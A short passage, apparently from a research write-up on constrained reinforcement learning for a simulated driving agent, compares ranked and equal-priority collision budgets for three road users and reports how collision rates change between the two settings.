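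Ranking the harms helped here even though each had its own budget. When the researchers gave all three road users the same low priority, collisions rose from 9% to 18% of episodes, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%. This change also weakened the penalties for the cyclist and the vehicle alongside, so some of the increase may come from weaker penalties overall. But even with the ranking, the agent exceeded all three collision budgets, and in that situation the designer has to decide which excess it should correct first. Separate budgets remove the need for that decision only if some policy meets them all and training finds it.
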